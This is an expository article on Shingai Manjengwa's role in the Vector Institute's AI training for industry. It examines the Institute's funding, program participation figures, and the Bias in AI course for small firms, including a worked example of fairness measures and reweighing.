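# Shingai Manjengwa at the Vector Institute: technical education and AI training for industry

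## The Vector Institute's training mission and Manjengwa's role, 2017 to 2023

Shingai Manjengwa is a data scientist and educator who led technical education at the Vector Institute, an independent non-profit institute for artificial intelligence (AI) research in Toronto, in the early 2020s. Technical education there means teaching AI to working people and their employers, and the Institute's pages also call it professional development. When Manjengwa took the job, she already had her own company, Fireside Analytics, which makes data science courses. She later ran AI education at Mila, Vector's sister institute in Montreal.

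### Why Toronto built an institute

Vector opened in March 2017. It focuses on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and especially on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks at the University of Toronto when most of the field thought they were a dead end, and by the mid-2010s American technology companies were hiring the people he and his colleagues had trained. Balakrishnan's *The Vector Institute at five* (2022) reports that in July 2016 the researcher and startup founder Brendan Frey told a gathering of Canadian bankers and executives at a lakeside cottage that one of his doctoral students had just gone to Google for about a million dollars a year, half in cash and half in stock.

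Besides the problem of salaries, few Canadian companies had much work for such a graduate. Tomi Poutanen, one of Vector's founders, told Balakrishnan that when he came back from Silicon Valley in 2011, he found Toronto's technology community "completely blind to what machine learning could do". He was describing a problem of AI adoption, meaning an organization's use of AI in its ordinary work, which surveys usually measure as a share of firms. Two years after Vector opened, the consulting firm Deloitte found that at least 71 percent of Canadian businesses still had not begun with AI.

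The founders hoped to solve both problems at once by bringing enough good researchers together that students would come to learn from them and companies would come to hire the students. Jordan Jacobs, another founder, recalled that a similar earlier attempt had failed because "no one cared". This time the group had Ed Clark, the retired chief executive of TD Bank, who phoned the heads of some of the country's largest companies and told them they had to sponsor the institute.

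### Who pays, and what sponsors get

According to the Vector Institute's *Annual Report* for 2019-20, the Institute started with commitments of $135 million (Canadian) over its first five years from the Province of Ontario, the federal government and industry. The federal share passes through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which administers the national AI research strategy. In the year to March 2020, Vector took in $27.4 million, including $10.3 million from Ontario, $5.5 million from the federal government and $8.7 million from industry partners. Public money made up a little under three-fifths of the total, and industry money a little under a third.

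Vector had 47 sponsors at that point. The 27 in the upper tiers, among them the big banks, Google, Shopify, Air Canada and the car-parts maker Magna, paid in cash. The other 20, AI startups and young growing firms, contributed time and expertise. In return, sponsors could send staff to work on joint projects with Vector's researchers, book private meetings with researchers for advice on a particular technical problem, recruit from Vector's students, and put their employees through its courses. They could also run experiments on Vector's computers instead of buying their own. The Institute told Balakrishnan that any intellectual property created at Vector belongs to Vector, not to the sponsors.

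Clark said openly that patriotism would not keep these companies involved for long, and that executives would eventually ask "What do I get out of it?" Training is one of the few benefits a sponsor can see within a year. The courses therefore helped keep the Institute funded as well as serving a public purpose, which is useful to remember when reading Vector's accounts of how well they went.

Opinions differ on whether the wider bargain worked. Jim Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer unrelated to Geoffrey Hinton, called Vector "a Canadian-funded skunkworks" for foreign technology giants, based on his own analysis of its researchers' patent filings. The Institute replied that it had never had sponsorship agreements with many of the companies he listed. Sponsors seem to have been content. Of the 26 paying sponsors whose terms were up for renewal, 24 renewed, though this doesn't show whether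 they valued the courses, the recruiting or the goodwill. But Clark, by then chair of Vector's board, said "The companies aren't there yet" when asked in 2022 whether Canadian companies had become better at AI.

### Two routes to a trained workforce

Vector Institute's *Three-year Strategy* for 2020-23 guided the Institute for most of Manjengwa's time there. Part of the mission it restates is to give Canadian companies and public bodies the staff, training and other support to use AI as well as anyone in their field. The Institute set itself four goals: to become one of the world's ten leading centres for machine learning research, to expand its work with industry through talent, training and applied projects, to open up health data for research, and to publish on the social and economic effects of AI. Before the pandemic, staff had consulted researchers, companies and entrepreneurs for more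 than six months and heard, among other things, that Vector should expand its teaching of industry professionals and offer broader educational programming. The chair and president wrote in Vector Institute's *Annual Report* (2021) that the strategy began just as Ontario was heading into lockdown.

Vector had two ways of adding to the supply of people with AI skills, and they differ in whom they reach and how fast.

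One of Vector's training goals is to produce graduates, which it does through Ontario's universities with $10 million that the province added for the purpose in 2018-19. A committee of company representatives and professors reviews master's programs and recognizes those that teach what employers want. By March 2020 it had recognized 22 programs at 11 universities. Four were new degrees, and 12 were existing programs to which universities had added AI courses or a specialization. Some are well outside computer science, such as a management analytics degree at Queen's University and a health policy degree at the University of Toronto with an emphasis on AI in health systems. Vector also awards entrance scholarships of $17,500 to attract strong applicants, and it announced 76 in 2019-20.

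Enrolment grew quickly. On March 31, 2020, the Vector Institute counted 1,130 students, including 815 in recognized programs and 315 who had put together an AI-focused course of study within another degree. A year earlier, those two groups had just over 200 and 192 students. Some of the growth probably didn't come from new enrolment, since the committee recognized seven more programs during the year and any students already in them would have been added to the count.

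Vector also tried to steer these students toward Ontario employers. It ran career fairs and, in December 2019, opened an online job board called the Digital Talent Hub. By the following March, 435 candidates had profiles on the board and 35 employers had posted 223 jobs. More than 90 people from the Vector community, which includes researchers as well as master's graduates, had by then found work with Vector's sponsors. This is the closest the Institute's figures come to measuring an outcome for this route, but it doesn't show how many of the 90 would have found such jobs anyway.

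The other route is upskilling, which means teaching people already in work the skills that a new technology requires. A master's degree takes a year or two, and a company must then hire the graduate and find a role for them. An employee who takes a course already knows the business and can be back at work the next week. The Institute argued for teaching people throughout a company because an AI project needs agreement at several levels. A data scientist can build a model that predicts which customers will leave, but the company benefits only if a manager understands the predictions well enough to act on them and an executive is willing to pay for the model.

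Vector therefore taught technical methods to technical staff and something closer to AI literacy to everyone else. AI literacy means understanding AI well enough to use it, question it and judge its risks, but not well enough to build it.

For this second route, the Vector Institute's strategy set a target of training 3,000 participants over three years, alongside 10 applied AI projects with sponsors. Garth Gibson, then president, described the plan for industry as "massively scaling up" programs that already worked. But the target averages 1,000 people a year, and Vector's industry programs and courses had drawn 926 participants in 2019-20, before the strategy began. If the Institute counted both figures in the same way, that is an increase of only about 8 percent. The target also covered only attendance, not what participants would learn or whether their employers would go on to use AI.

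Vector spent $18.5 million in 2019-20, of which $666,000, or about 3.6 percent, went to what its accounts list as industry skills training. Some of the cost, particularly staff time, may sit under other headings. Even so, the operation that Manjengwa would soon direct was a small part of an institute that mainly did research.

### From retail data to online courses

Neither the strategy nor the 2019-20 annual report mentions Manjengwa. Public information about her comes from interviews, event biographies and a profile the Institute published in March 2022, Gormely's *Vector’s Shingai Manjengwa named one of Ryerson DMZ’s Women of the Year*. Most of these sources rely on her own account or were written to introduce her to an audience, so they are more reliable on where she worked than on the quality of her work.

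She grew up in Harare, Zimbabwe, and took a commerce degree at the University of Cape Town with majors in politics, philosophy and economics. In her first job, she analysed point-of-sale data, the records from shop tills, for retailers and consumer brands such as Colgate. In an interview with the education outlet Edugist, *Pockets of excellence of people are breaking barriers*, she said that she learned SQL, the standard language for querying databases, from colleagues and the manual rather than in modules. She told Gormely that the job was essentially to ask developers how their systems worked and explain the answers to the business side, and she has described herself as a translator ever since.

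Manjengwa moved to Canada in 2013, earned a master's degree in business analytics from New York University's Stern School of Business, and founded Fireside Analytics in Toronto in 2015. She meant it to be a consulting firm that would analyze clients' datasets and write reports. But clients wanted to know how she had reached her conclusions at least as much as they wanted the conclusions, so the company turned to teaching. A chance meeting with people from IBM led her to write material for Cognitive Class, IBM's free online learning platform, and Fireside's courses later appeared on Coursera. She built them around workplace case studies and assumed no prior knowledge. She also founded a private high school that teaches data science and wrote a children's book on the subject, *The Computer and the Cancelled Music Lessons*.

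Her biographies repeatedly cite the number of registered learners on those courses. It was over 400,000 in March 2020 and over 500,000 in the biography that ARMA Canada, a records management association, published when she was a director at Vector. WISE's *Shingai Manjengwa*, a later profile from an education summit in Qatar, still puts it at over 500,000. None of these biographies includes a completion rate, and many people who register for courses on a free platform never finish or even start them. The number is good evidence that her courses reached a very large audience, but it doesn't show how much that audience learned.

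Manjengwa joined Vector because at Fireside, she told Edugist, she had come to feel that "the limitation was me": she could produce material only as fast as she could master a subject or find an expert in it. Vector gave her access to more than 600 researchers, who together covered more topics than one person could know well.

### Her posts at Vector and their dates

No exact start or end date for Manjengwa's time at the Institute is public, but she was there by March 2020. Invest Ottawa's *AI and Machine Learning Fundamentals*, a notice for a free one-day workshop on March 30 of that year, describes her as Vector's Technical Education Specialist, whose job was to create and adapt its teaching programs. The workshop, which the organizers postponed, was to teach up to 30 people without a technical background to tell the main kinds of machine learning apart and to sketch a business plan that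 used one of them.

She was still a Technical Education Specialist in October 2020, when the Public Policy Forum (2020), a Canadian think tank, gave her its Emerging Leader Award. By February 2021, when the Vector Institute (2021) quoted her in its announcement of a new course for small firms, she was Director of Professional Development. She was therefore probably promoted between those dates, though this is uncertain because event biographies go out of date. For example, FWD50's *Shingai Manjengwa*, a speaker page for a conference on digital government, describes her current post at Mila, but its heading still calls her a Technical Education Specialist at Vector.

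She was still a director in March 2022, when Gormely's profile appeared. By October 18, 2023 she had moved to ChainML, a Toronto AI company. Big Data Toronto's *Shingai Manjengwa* lists her as speaking that day as ChainML's Head of AI Education. She held the same kind of post when she spoke to Edugist at the WISE 11 summit in late 2023, and she later joined Mila as Senior Director, Education and Development. Vector had a new Director of Professional Development, Sedef Akinli Kocak, by the time of an undated event on generative AI in Vector Institute's *Business Insights* series. The event took place in late April 2023 or later, because one of its talks reported on a roundtable that Vector Institute's *AI thought leaders on adopting generative AI* (2023) dates to late April.

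Sources give two titles for the same director's job that Manjengwa held at Vector. Public Policy Forum's podcast page, *Shingai Manjengwa on why we shouldn’t fear AI*, lists her as Vector's former director of professional development, while FWD50 lists her as the institute's former Director of Technical Education. The ARMA Canada biography combines the two as "Director of Professional Development/ Technical Education", and Manjengwa, speaking as Director of Professional Development in the February 2021 announcement, called Vector's courses its "technical education initiatives".

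## Courses for companies, public bodies and professionals, 2020 to 2023

Manjengwa's job at Vector was to turn AI research into something companies could use. Gormely lists courses, talks, blog posts and workshops among the results. She translates by breaking a subject down into its basic concepts and asking a lot of questions. In Boniface's Edugist interview, *Pockets of excellence of people are breaking barriers at the frontier*, Manjengwa said she feels for professionals who have to learn under pressure, as she once did.

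Vector's researchers supplied the technical material, so Manjengwa could concentrate on how to present it. In a February 2021 Vector Institute announcement, she said that all of the institute's technical education combined rigorous academic content with real business applications.

### A one-day course for managers

The most detailed public plan for a course that names Manjengwa is for the postponed March 2020 workshop, at which she was to be the speaker. Vector designed the workshop with Invest Ottawa, the city's economic development agency, for people outside technical jobs who wanted to bring AI into their company, work with AI specialists or prepare for a career change.

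The day was to cover the history and vocabulary of AI, the common types of machine learning, ethics, and how a company adopts the technology. Besides listening, participants would do role-playing exercises, talk to specialists and get coaching in small groups. Invest Ottawa listed five things they would be able to do afterwards, each with some practical use for a manager:

- Tell types of machine learning apart. Some systems learn from examples with known answers, some look for groups in unlabelled data, and some learn by trial and reward. A manager who knows this can see that a model for predicting late payments needs old records of who paid late.
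- Explain why machine learning matters. This helps mostly with persuasion, for example when a manager has to ask for a budget.
- Explain how learning systems support business processes and influence strategy. A manager can then separate a tool that speeds up one task, such as sorting invoices, from one that changes what the company can sell.
- Put the steps of a machine learning project in order. Teams normally collect and clean data before they train a model, and test it before they rely on it. Someone who knows the order can set a realistic schedule and notice when a supplier promises results without having looked at the data.
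- Write a high-level business plan for using AI. The plan had to identify something worth predicting, the data it would require and the resources to do it.

The business plan is the most useful of the five outcomes, because it makes people apply the ideas to an organization and gives them a document to take back to work. The day's program included ethics, but none of the outcomes concerns it. The notice gives no new date, so the course plan is evidence of what Manjengwa intended to teach but not of how well the course worked.

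### The move online

Vector's annual reports describe far more training than this, but they don't mention Manjengwa as a leader or adviser for any of it, and they credit other people with particular programs. Judging by her title, director of professional development, she probably oversaw much of what the Institute calls its professional development programming, which includes seminars, bootcamps and courses for small firms. The title gives little indication of which courses she designed or taught.

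According to the Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2020-21*, Vector's offices were closed for about 60 percent of that year, and it offered all its industry programs online. Four certificate courses taught sponsors' technical staff machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns through trial and reward. The courses ended with a project from the participant's own company, and 37 people took them. The Endless Summer School, a seminar series in which Vector researchers taught recent techniques to practitioners, drew 423 participants to six sessions. Several sessions dealt with problems that the pandemic had made urgent, such as dataset shift, where a model loses accuracy because the world no longer resembles its training data.

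The Business Insights series, for executives and other non-technical staff, had 424 participants in four sessions on subjects such as AI governance and hiring. Its audience was the closest to that of the Ottawa workshop. Vector also began a course on bias in AI for small firms.

Sponsors could also join projects in which their staff worked beside Vector researchers for months. One project, on software that processes human language, involved 16 sponsors. The insurer Manulife afterwards founded its own academy on the subject and hired a Vector researcher for it, which is better evidence that the company changed than attendance figures are. Manulife later stopped sponsoring Vector, as Balakrishnan notes. That could mean it was dissatisfied or no longer needed the help.

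### Bootcamps, caregivers and small firms

The next year's main addition for sponsors was the bootcamp, a three-day session in which teams built a first version of a system for their own company. Balakrishnan describes "a 170-person bootcamp", but the Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2021–22* gives 170 as the total for several bootcamps. One of them taught forecasting with deep learning. A participant from a sponsor said that the bootcamp, with the work before and after it, had compressed about six months of work into four to six weeks. The Institute chose that quotation for its report, so it probably comes from one of the more satisfied teams.

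Another bootcamp taught ways to use sensitive data without exposing it. Its 55 participants studied differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person, and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. They also studied multi-party computation, in which several organizations calculate a joint result without showing each other their records. Vector's engineering, industry, research and health teams ran the bootcamp, and each participant was to leave with a basic working prototype.

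Vector also taught people from outside its sponsor organizations. More than 500 people attended three introductory sessions on AI for manufacturing, services and logistics. Mothers and Machine Learning, a six-week course with financial support for caregivers, had 39 graduates in its first run. Vector credits the course's design to the physicist Juan Felipe Carrasquilla Álvarez, a member of its faculty.

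FastLane, the largest new effort, is a set of workshops, events and projects for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in Canada are firms with fewer than 500 employees. Most of these firms can't afford an AI research team or a major sponsorship. Federal money for turning research into products helps pay for FastLane. Vector's main report dates the launch to December 2021, while the web version, the *2021-22 Annual Report*, gives fall 2021. Both report 64 companies at the start and about 1,300 hours of engagement by the end of March, or about 20 hours per company. That is enough for a short course and some advice, but hardly enough to build and install a working system.

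The Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2022-2023* counts 176 member firms in FastLane, 98 of which had joined that year. It also describes a four-month version in which Vector placed junior machine learning staff in a company. Beatdapp, one of the companies that took part, hired both of the people placed there. Another member, A.I. Vali, makes a device for detecting cancer and had trouble getting enough patient data without asking hospitals to share it widely. It learned of the privacy bootcamp through FastLane and began building the bootcamp's techniques into its product. Both firms changed what they did, but Vector selected these examples and doesn't say how many other members made similar changes.

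### Health workers, students and government

Vector began training health workers in 2020-21 in partnership with the Michener Institute of Education, the teaching arm of Toronto's University Health Network. The federally funded Future Skills Centre paid for the training. The partners developed one certificate program for clinicians and another for senior health executives. Clinicians learned how different kinds of algorithms work, where bias can enter the data and what ethical trade-offs a hospital makes when it uses a model on patients. Executives studied whether their organizations were ready for AI and how to plan for it.

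The Vector Institute counted 54 clinicians and 16 leaders from 37 institutions in its certificate programs in 2021-22, and reported that the programs had trained over 170 clinicians and over 50 leaders by March 2023. The industry totals are much larger, but they also include people who attended only a single seminar. The Institute says some of the clinicians were already working to introduce AI in their hospitals, but does not say how many.

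The introductory machine learning course for Black and Indigenous college and university students began in 2021-22. It aimed to widen the group from which AI researchers and employees come, rather than to upskill workers. Over six weeks, students learned common algorithms and how to build and improve a model. More than 100 people applied, and the first class came from 19 institutions, although the Vector Institute doesn't give the class's size. At least two members of that class went on to internships at Vector. One of them, Wintta Ghebreiyesus, a doctoral student in aerospace engineering, joined a team working on AI for customer service and loyalty programs.

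Vector's mission also includes public institutions, but there is little evidence that it trained government staff in these years. The privacy bootcamp's participants came from 20 organizations in health, industry and government, with no breakdown by sector. A fall 2022 project on managing AI risk brought regulators and governments together with companies, and one of its topics was a proposed federal law on AI. It seems to have been closer to a working group than a course. The public sector's share is larger if hospitals count as public bodies, but none of the reports includes a figure for civil servants trained.

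### What the totals count

The table shows participants in the main programs for industry, with the Institute's own totals for all programs below them.

| Program | Audience | 2020-21 | 2021-22 | 2022-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate courses | Sponsors' technical staff | 37 | not listed | not listed |
| Endless Summer School | Technical staff | 423 | 229 | 260 |
| Business Insights | Non-technical staff | 424 | 300 | 267 |
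| Three-day bootcamps | Mostly sponsors' technical staff | not listed | 170 | 175 (forecasting only) |
| Projects with researchers | Mostly sponsors' technical staff | 211 | 380+ | 800+ |
| Institute's total | All | 4,227 | 6,300+ | 6,300+ |

The Vector Institute's count of 4,227 "participants in Vector industry programming" for 2020-21 almost certainly includes people who took no training. The Institute's separate figures for six kinds of program add up to 2,553, including 1,420 people in programs and events for startups, SMEs and the public. The remaining 1,674 matches the figure given elsewhere in the report for student attendance at career events. If the Institute included those students, they made up about 40 percent of the total.

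The later totals are harder to check. The Vector Institute reports that more than 6,300 participants were "upskilled or trained" in 2021-22, and gives the same figure for the following year. Industry programs with their own counts add up to roughly 2,200 in one year and 3,000 in the other, which leaves more than half of each total unexplained. That remainder isn't necessarily wrong, because some programs have no count, including FastLane's workshops in their first months, but nobody outside the Institute can tell what it consists of.

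Even on the narrower counts, Vector comfortably passed its target of 3,000 participants in three years. The total grew, but participation in its regular teaching fell. The summer school and Business Insights together drew 847 participants in 2020-21 and just under 530 in each of the next two years. Someone who attended several sessions may also have been counted more than once.

The accounts don't help much either. Spending on "industry skills training" fell from $666,000 in 2019-20 to about $62,000 in 2021-22, which would be less than $10 per participant. Even online teaching costs more than that, so most of the spending must appear under other headings.

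Balakrishnan reports that Vector trained more than 40 of its sponsor companies in 2020-21. The annual report for that year does not include this figure, and the 40 companies mentioned there came to career events to recruit students. The claim is plausible, since Vector had 46 sponsors at the time and may have given Balakrishnan the figure directly. But in the same article, Balakrishnan describes 38 participants in one-to-one meetings with researchers as "nearly 40 different companies", so the claim deserves some caution.

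### Did the companies change?

These figures don't show whether companies used AI more or better afterwards. In 2022 Clark, Vector's chair, admitted to Balakrishnan that Canadian companies weren't there yet and said Vector was still learning how to let companies make good use of it. He gave two banks, TD and RBC, as examples of progress. TD had bought an AI startup and RBC had built a strong group of its own, so neither owed its position mainly to courses.

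Surveys that Vector produced with Deloitte are consistent with his view. In 2020-21, 57 percent of Ontario companies said they sold AI products or used AI to sell their main ones. A year later, after the busiest year of training so far, 53 percent of the chief executives surveyed said the same. The small drop probably means nothing, and a few thousand seminar places could hardly have changed a provincial average in a year. But the Institute can't cite these surveys as evidence that the training worked.

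Nihar Dalmia, a partner in Deloitte's AI practice, gave Balakrishnan one explanation, which was that businesses also need experts in "change management, ethics, process improvement, human capital", and research institutes couldn't supply all of this themselves. Deloitte sells that kind of help, so Dalmia had an interest in making the point, and it sponsors Vector, so he also had a reason to be polite about it. He still seems right, and Vector gave much the same reason for teaching managers and executives. Business Insights and the Ottawa workshop covered some of these subjects, but in sessions of a day or less.

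Jim Hinton made a more basic objection, that Vector mainly served foreign technology giants. He wanted Canada to "stop feeding the lions" and support young Canadian firms. The Institute replied that many of the companies on his list had never been sponsors, and that its agreement with Uber had ended when Uber closed its Canadian research operation. The reply is fair but incomplete, because Google and Nvidia were also on the list and both were top-tier sponsors.

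Hinton's evidence was about patents, and his argument is weaker for training. Many of the people on Vector's courses worked for Canadian banks, retailers and telephone companies, and even a foreign sponsor's staff may later take their skills to a Canadian employer. It isn't possible to say who gained most without a breakdown of participants by company. FastLane, which Vector had started about a year before the article, was at least a step in the direction Hinton wanted.

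### Training since 2023

Most of these formats outlasted Manjengwa's time at Vector. The Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* reports more than 5,300 participants, about a thousand fewer than in her last years there. Bootcamps were still the main offer for sponsors. The pension fund OMERS had by then sent over 100 employees to Vector's sessions, and engineers from Hitachi Rail practised finding anomalies in data similar to that from their track and train sensors. FastLane had "more than 175" firms, about as many as two years earlier, so after its fast early growth, either firms had stopped joining or new ones were only replacing those that left.

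The same report contains more specific results from small firms. Bell Kearns, a five-person investment consultancy, worked with Vector to build a tool that summarizes quarterly reports and saves over 40 hours each time. PAVE AI, which automates vehicle inspections, says its new models save the monthly workload of 20 full-time roles. These are also success stories, but the time saved is a much better measure than attendance. Vector had also begun a joint project on change management, the gap Dalmia had pointed out.

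In December 2025 the Vector Institute still listed FastLane, the clinician and health leader programs, the course on bias and the machine learning course for Black and Indigenous students. It did not list the summer school or Business Insights. Three-day workshops for partners' staff continue the bootcamp format, and a six-week course for caregivers on parental leave closely resembles Mothers and Machine Learning. A newer course, Excel to AI, teaches Python programming to people who analyze data in spreadsheets.

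Vector also teaches through universities. The University of Toronto's *Department of Computer Science, Vector Institute launch Technology UpSkilling Program* describes short credentials in machine learning for people who want technical jobs. The University of Waterloo's *WatSPEED and Vector Institute collaborate to accelerate AI adoption in Canada* announced a pilot course, Managing AI Projects, for June 19, 2025. Like the Ottawa workshop five years earlier, it lasts one day and is open to people without technical jobs, but it is online and meant for project managers and team leads who already have an AI project to run.

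## The Bias in AI program for small and medium-sized firms, 2021 to 2022

Bias in AI is the best-documented course from Manjengwa's time as director. The five-week online program for data science teams at small and medium-sized firms began on February 1, 2021. It covered bias in software that works with text or images, where bias means that a system treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason.

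In the Vector Institute's launch announcement, Manjengwa said that small firms were taking up AI and had to be able to deal with biases that "can generate unfair outcomes and erode trust". In *Beating bias*, an article from the Toronto innovation hub MaRS that seems to date from 2022, she gave the example of someone who uploads a photo of a mole to a health platform and is told it is fine. The mole is in fact a melanoma that doctors could have treated early.

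The same article credits "her team" with creating the course, but little else has been published about her part in it. Sayyed Nezhadi, a doctoral candidate and technology executive, taught the first session with teaching assistants and guest speakers. Melissa Valdez was course manager in 2022. *Bias in AI Program* (Woods, 2022), the fullest account of that year's course, doesn't mention Manjengwa. There is no evidence that she taught the course or wrote its technical material.

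The National Research Council of Canada Industrial Research Assistance Program (NRC IRAP), which funds and advises SMEs, paid for the first session. The first course filled up before it started, and the Vector Institute counted 26 participants from 10 firms. According to the Vector Institute's *Unlock responsible AI solutions*, a web page published after FastLane began, a company paid $500 plus tax for up to three people. It had to send at least two so that they could work on problems together, and participants needed experience building neural networks. The $500 was apparently a subsidized price, since Vector told firms rejected by NRC IRAP, on the same page, to ask it about the cost.

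### How bias gets into a model

The course used two language models, GPT-2 and BERT. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the words before it, and BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the words people wrote more probable. If "she" follows "nurse" more often than "he" does in the training text, the model makes fewer errors by predicting "she", so it learns the association without a programmer adding it. A firm that builds a résumé screener on such a model can inherit the association even if the firm's own data don't contain it.

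Small firms can't easily avoid bias by collecting better text. Foteini Agrafioti, who headed the AI laboratory at the bank RBC, told MaRS that new data are very expensive, so developers reuse sources such as Wikipedia and social media, which carry the biases of the people who wrote them.

An image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, can go wrong just because it has seen too few examples of some people. Suppose a model classifies 900 light-skinned faces and 100 dark-skinned ones, and gets 2 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second wrong. It makes only 38 mistakes in 1,000, so a developer who looks at the total sees 96 percent accuracy and may not notice the problem. MaRS reports a similar gap in IBM's products, which once identified gender correctly for 97 percent of light-skinned faces but only 78 percent of dark-skinned ones.

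More data won't fix every kind of bias. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes systemic, statistical and human bias, and holds that no AI system can be entirely free of the risk of bias. The shortage of dark-skinned faces is a statistical problem, but when a company has promoted too few women for decades, the bias is systemic, and its personnel records will reproduce it even if they are complete and accurate.

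### The 2022 syllabus

Eighteen people from six companies took the course between February and April 2022. They first learned the basics of language processing and computer vision, and tools and good practice for finding bias. They then trained a text model based on GPT-2 or BERT and analysed its bias. Woods doesn't describe the exercise, but a common method is to give a model two sentence openings that differ in one word, such as "He worked as a" and "She worked as a", and compare the jobs it predicts.

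Participants then built an image classifier, looked for what influenced its bias, and applied corrections to both models. One participant told the Vector Institute that the course also covered explainability (ways to find out why a model gave a particular answer) and included a "Kaggle-like project on model fairness". Kaggle is a website where data scientists compete to solve a problem with a shared dataset.

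Practice matters because corrections can have side effects. MaRS recounts that when OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data of its picture generator DALL-E 2, to avoid copying their biases toward women, the system produced fewer pictures of women overall. Someone who has only read about filtering might not think to check for that.

GPT-2 and BERT were no longer new in 2022 and are dated now, but they were sensible models to teach with because they are small enough for a student to change the data, retrain the model and see what difference it makes.

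For the final project, each company applied the methods to its own business and presented the result for evaluation. Woods describes two of the six projects.

### Armilla and the fairness of promotions

Armilla is a startup that tests other companies' AI models for faults. It launched with $1.5 million from investors including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to iNFOnews, a Canadian news site. Its team used a dataset of personnel records to examine whether promotions were fair to men and women. Dan Adamson, the chief executive, told Woods that the results "brought up both ethical and technical issues", and that the team had to experiment with corrections, including retraining a model.

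Neither gives the result. A project like this can show whether promotion rates differed in one dataset, and whether a correction narrows the gap in a model's predictions. It can't show why the rates differed or what happens at other employers. Even the question of whether the rates differed has more than one answer, as the following example shows. The example is invented and is not course material.

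| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 200 | 100 |
| Eligible for promotion | 100 | 30 |
| Promoted | 40 | 12 |
| Promoted, as a share of all employees | 20% | 12% |
| Promoted, as a share of those eligible | 40% | 40% |

Demographic parity, a common measure of fairness, requires the same promotion rate for every group. This company fails because men are much more likely to be promoted than women. It meets conditional demographic parity, which requires the same rate among people who are alike in some relevant respect, because men and women with the same eligibility are promoted at exactly the same rate.

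The measures give different results because half the men are eligible but only 30 percent of the women are. If only eligible people can be promoted, a group's overall promotion rate is its eligible share multiplied by the promotion rate among its eligible members. That is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for men and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for women. As long as the eligible shares differ and the company promotes anyone, it can't satisfy both measures.

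The second measure compares only eligible people, so it can't show whether the company decides eligibility fairly. The eligibility rule might require five years without a break, which counts against women who took parental leave, or experience leading a large project, which managers mostly give to men. If women had been eligible at the same rate as men, 50 women would have been eligible, and at a 40 percent promotion rate the company would have promoted 20 women instead of 12.

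If the company now wants to train a model on these records to suggest candidates, it can use reweighing to stop the model from learning the overall gap. Reweighing makes some records count more than others in training. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is the number of people who would have that combination if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

The company promoted 52 of its 300 employees, or 17.3 percent. At that rate, 17.33 of the 100 women and 34.67 of the 200 men would have been promoted. Each promoted woman therefore gets a weight of 17.33 / 12 = 1.44, and each promoted man 34.67 / 40 = 0.87. By the same method, women who weren't promoted get 0.94 and men who weren't get 1.03. In the weighted data, both groups have a promotion rate of 17.3 percent.

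However, the correction creates a gap on the other measure: among eligible employees, the weighted rates are now about 51 percent for women and 36 percent for men. Whether this repairs an unfairness or creates a new one depends on whether the eligibility rule was fair, which can't be determined from the weights. Reweighing also doesn't guarantee equal rates in the trained model's suggestions, so the company still has to test them. Adamson seems to have had such difficulties in mind when he praised the course for covering governance and ethics as well as technique.

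A company that can choose its own measure can pick one that makes it look good. This is a reason to take seriously another point Manjengwa made to MaRS, that people need somewhere to go for recourse and for "some sort of technical review on what algorithms do". She said that if she suspected Uber had charged her more than a colleague for the same trip, all she could do was go to the news.

Armilla AI's *Tier 1 Management Consultancy*, an undated case study with no known connection to Vector's course, shows what such a review can involve. Armilla checked a staff-planning tool on 438 employees, inferring their gender and ethnicity from their names and US census data. It compared rates of favourable outcomes between groups, following the method in a New York City law, and found no indication of bias. As described, the comparison was closer to the first measure than the second, so equally qualified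 people may still have had different chances.

### EthicalAI's synthetic faces

The other project came from EthicalAI, a small company in Concord, Ontario, that helps businesses use AI responsibly. Its team used generative models, which produce new data resembling their training data, to make variations of existing photographs of faces. They planned to add faces with underrepresented characteristics to the original dataset so that a model trained on it would be less likely to favour one type of face.

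Thor Jonsson, a co-founder, told Woods that the method was "not contingent on me labeling pictures of a man or a woman". That saves work, but a developer still needs labels for at least some of the pictures to check whether the new dataset is balanced, or whether the final model works equally well for everyone. Woods gives no accuracy figures from before or after the change. The project may have shown that the team could produce varied faces, but there is no published evidence that they made any recognition system fairer.

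Later research suggests that the idea was reasonable but harder to carry out than Jonsson implied. Science News' *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?* describes a 2025 experiment by Pavel Korshunov, Ketan Kotwal and colleagues, who trained face recognition models on about 10,000 faces each. A model trained on real photographs was right 85 percent of the time on average, 90 percent for white faces and 81 percent for African ones. One trained on balanced synthetic faces averaged only 75 percent. Its accuracy varied a third as much between groups, but partly because it was less accurate for most people.

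EthicalAI wanted to mix synthetic faces with real ones, which might avoid some of that loss, and Korshunov's group planned to try a mixture next. *SynthFaces* (2026) presents a dataset balanced by age, race and gender and reports more even results between groups, but warns that the models that generate the faces have biases of their own. Faces from groups that were rare in a generator's training data may come out less varied or less lifelike. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) found that models trained on synthetic faces typically did worst on African faces, so training on a dataset with equal numbers in every group can still produce worse results for some groups.

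### What participants learned

Almost all the evidence that the course worked is praise from participants, published on the Institute's website and in its annual report. Jonsson said that it "really advanced our understanding" of the research, and Adamson wanted every organization to send people. Both men ran companies that sold help with responsible AI, so they had a commercial interest in more firms worrying about bias. Their companies also already specialized in the subject, while the program was meant for small firms without the resources to keep up with research on bias. The experiences of the other four companies would be more informative.

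EthicalAI and Armilla show some signs of later activity. When Woods wrote, EthicalAI was extending its work to three-dimensional images and was interested in developing products from it. According to Armilla AI's *About Armilla*, the company now sells insurance against AI failures and prices it partly by evaluating clients' systems, though it was testing models before it took the course.

Participants received a certificate if they completed all the assignments and presented a final project. The Institute has not published how many people met this requirement, how they scored, or whether their companies tested for bias afterwards. The Institute could have given participants the same flawed dataset before and after the course, counted the problems they found each time, and asked them six months later what they had checked at work.

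The number of participants is unclear. The first two known groups total 44 people, but the Vector Institute's 2022-23 report gives 36 participants over four iterations. The 36 may include only participants in some of the sessions, or only those who finished.

### Bias work since 2022

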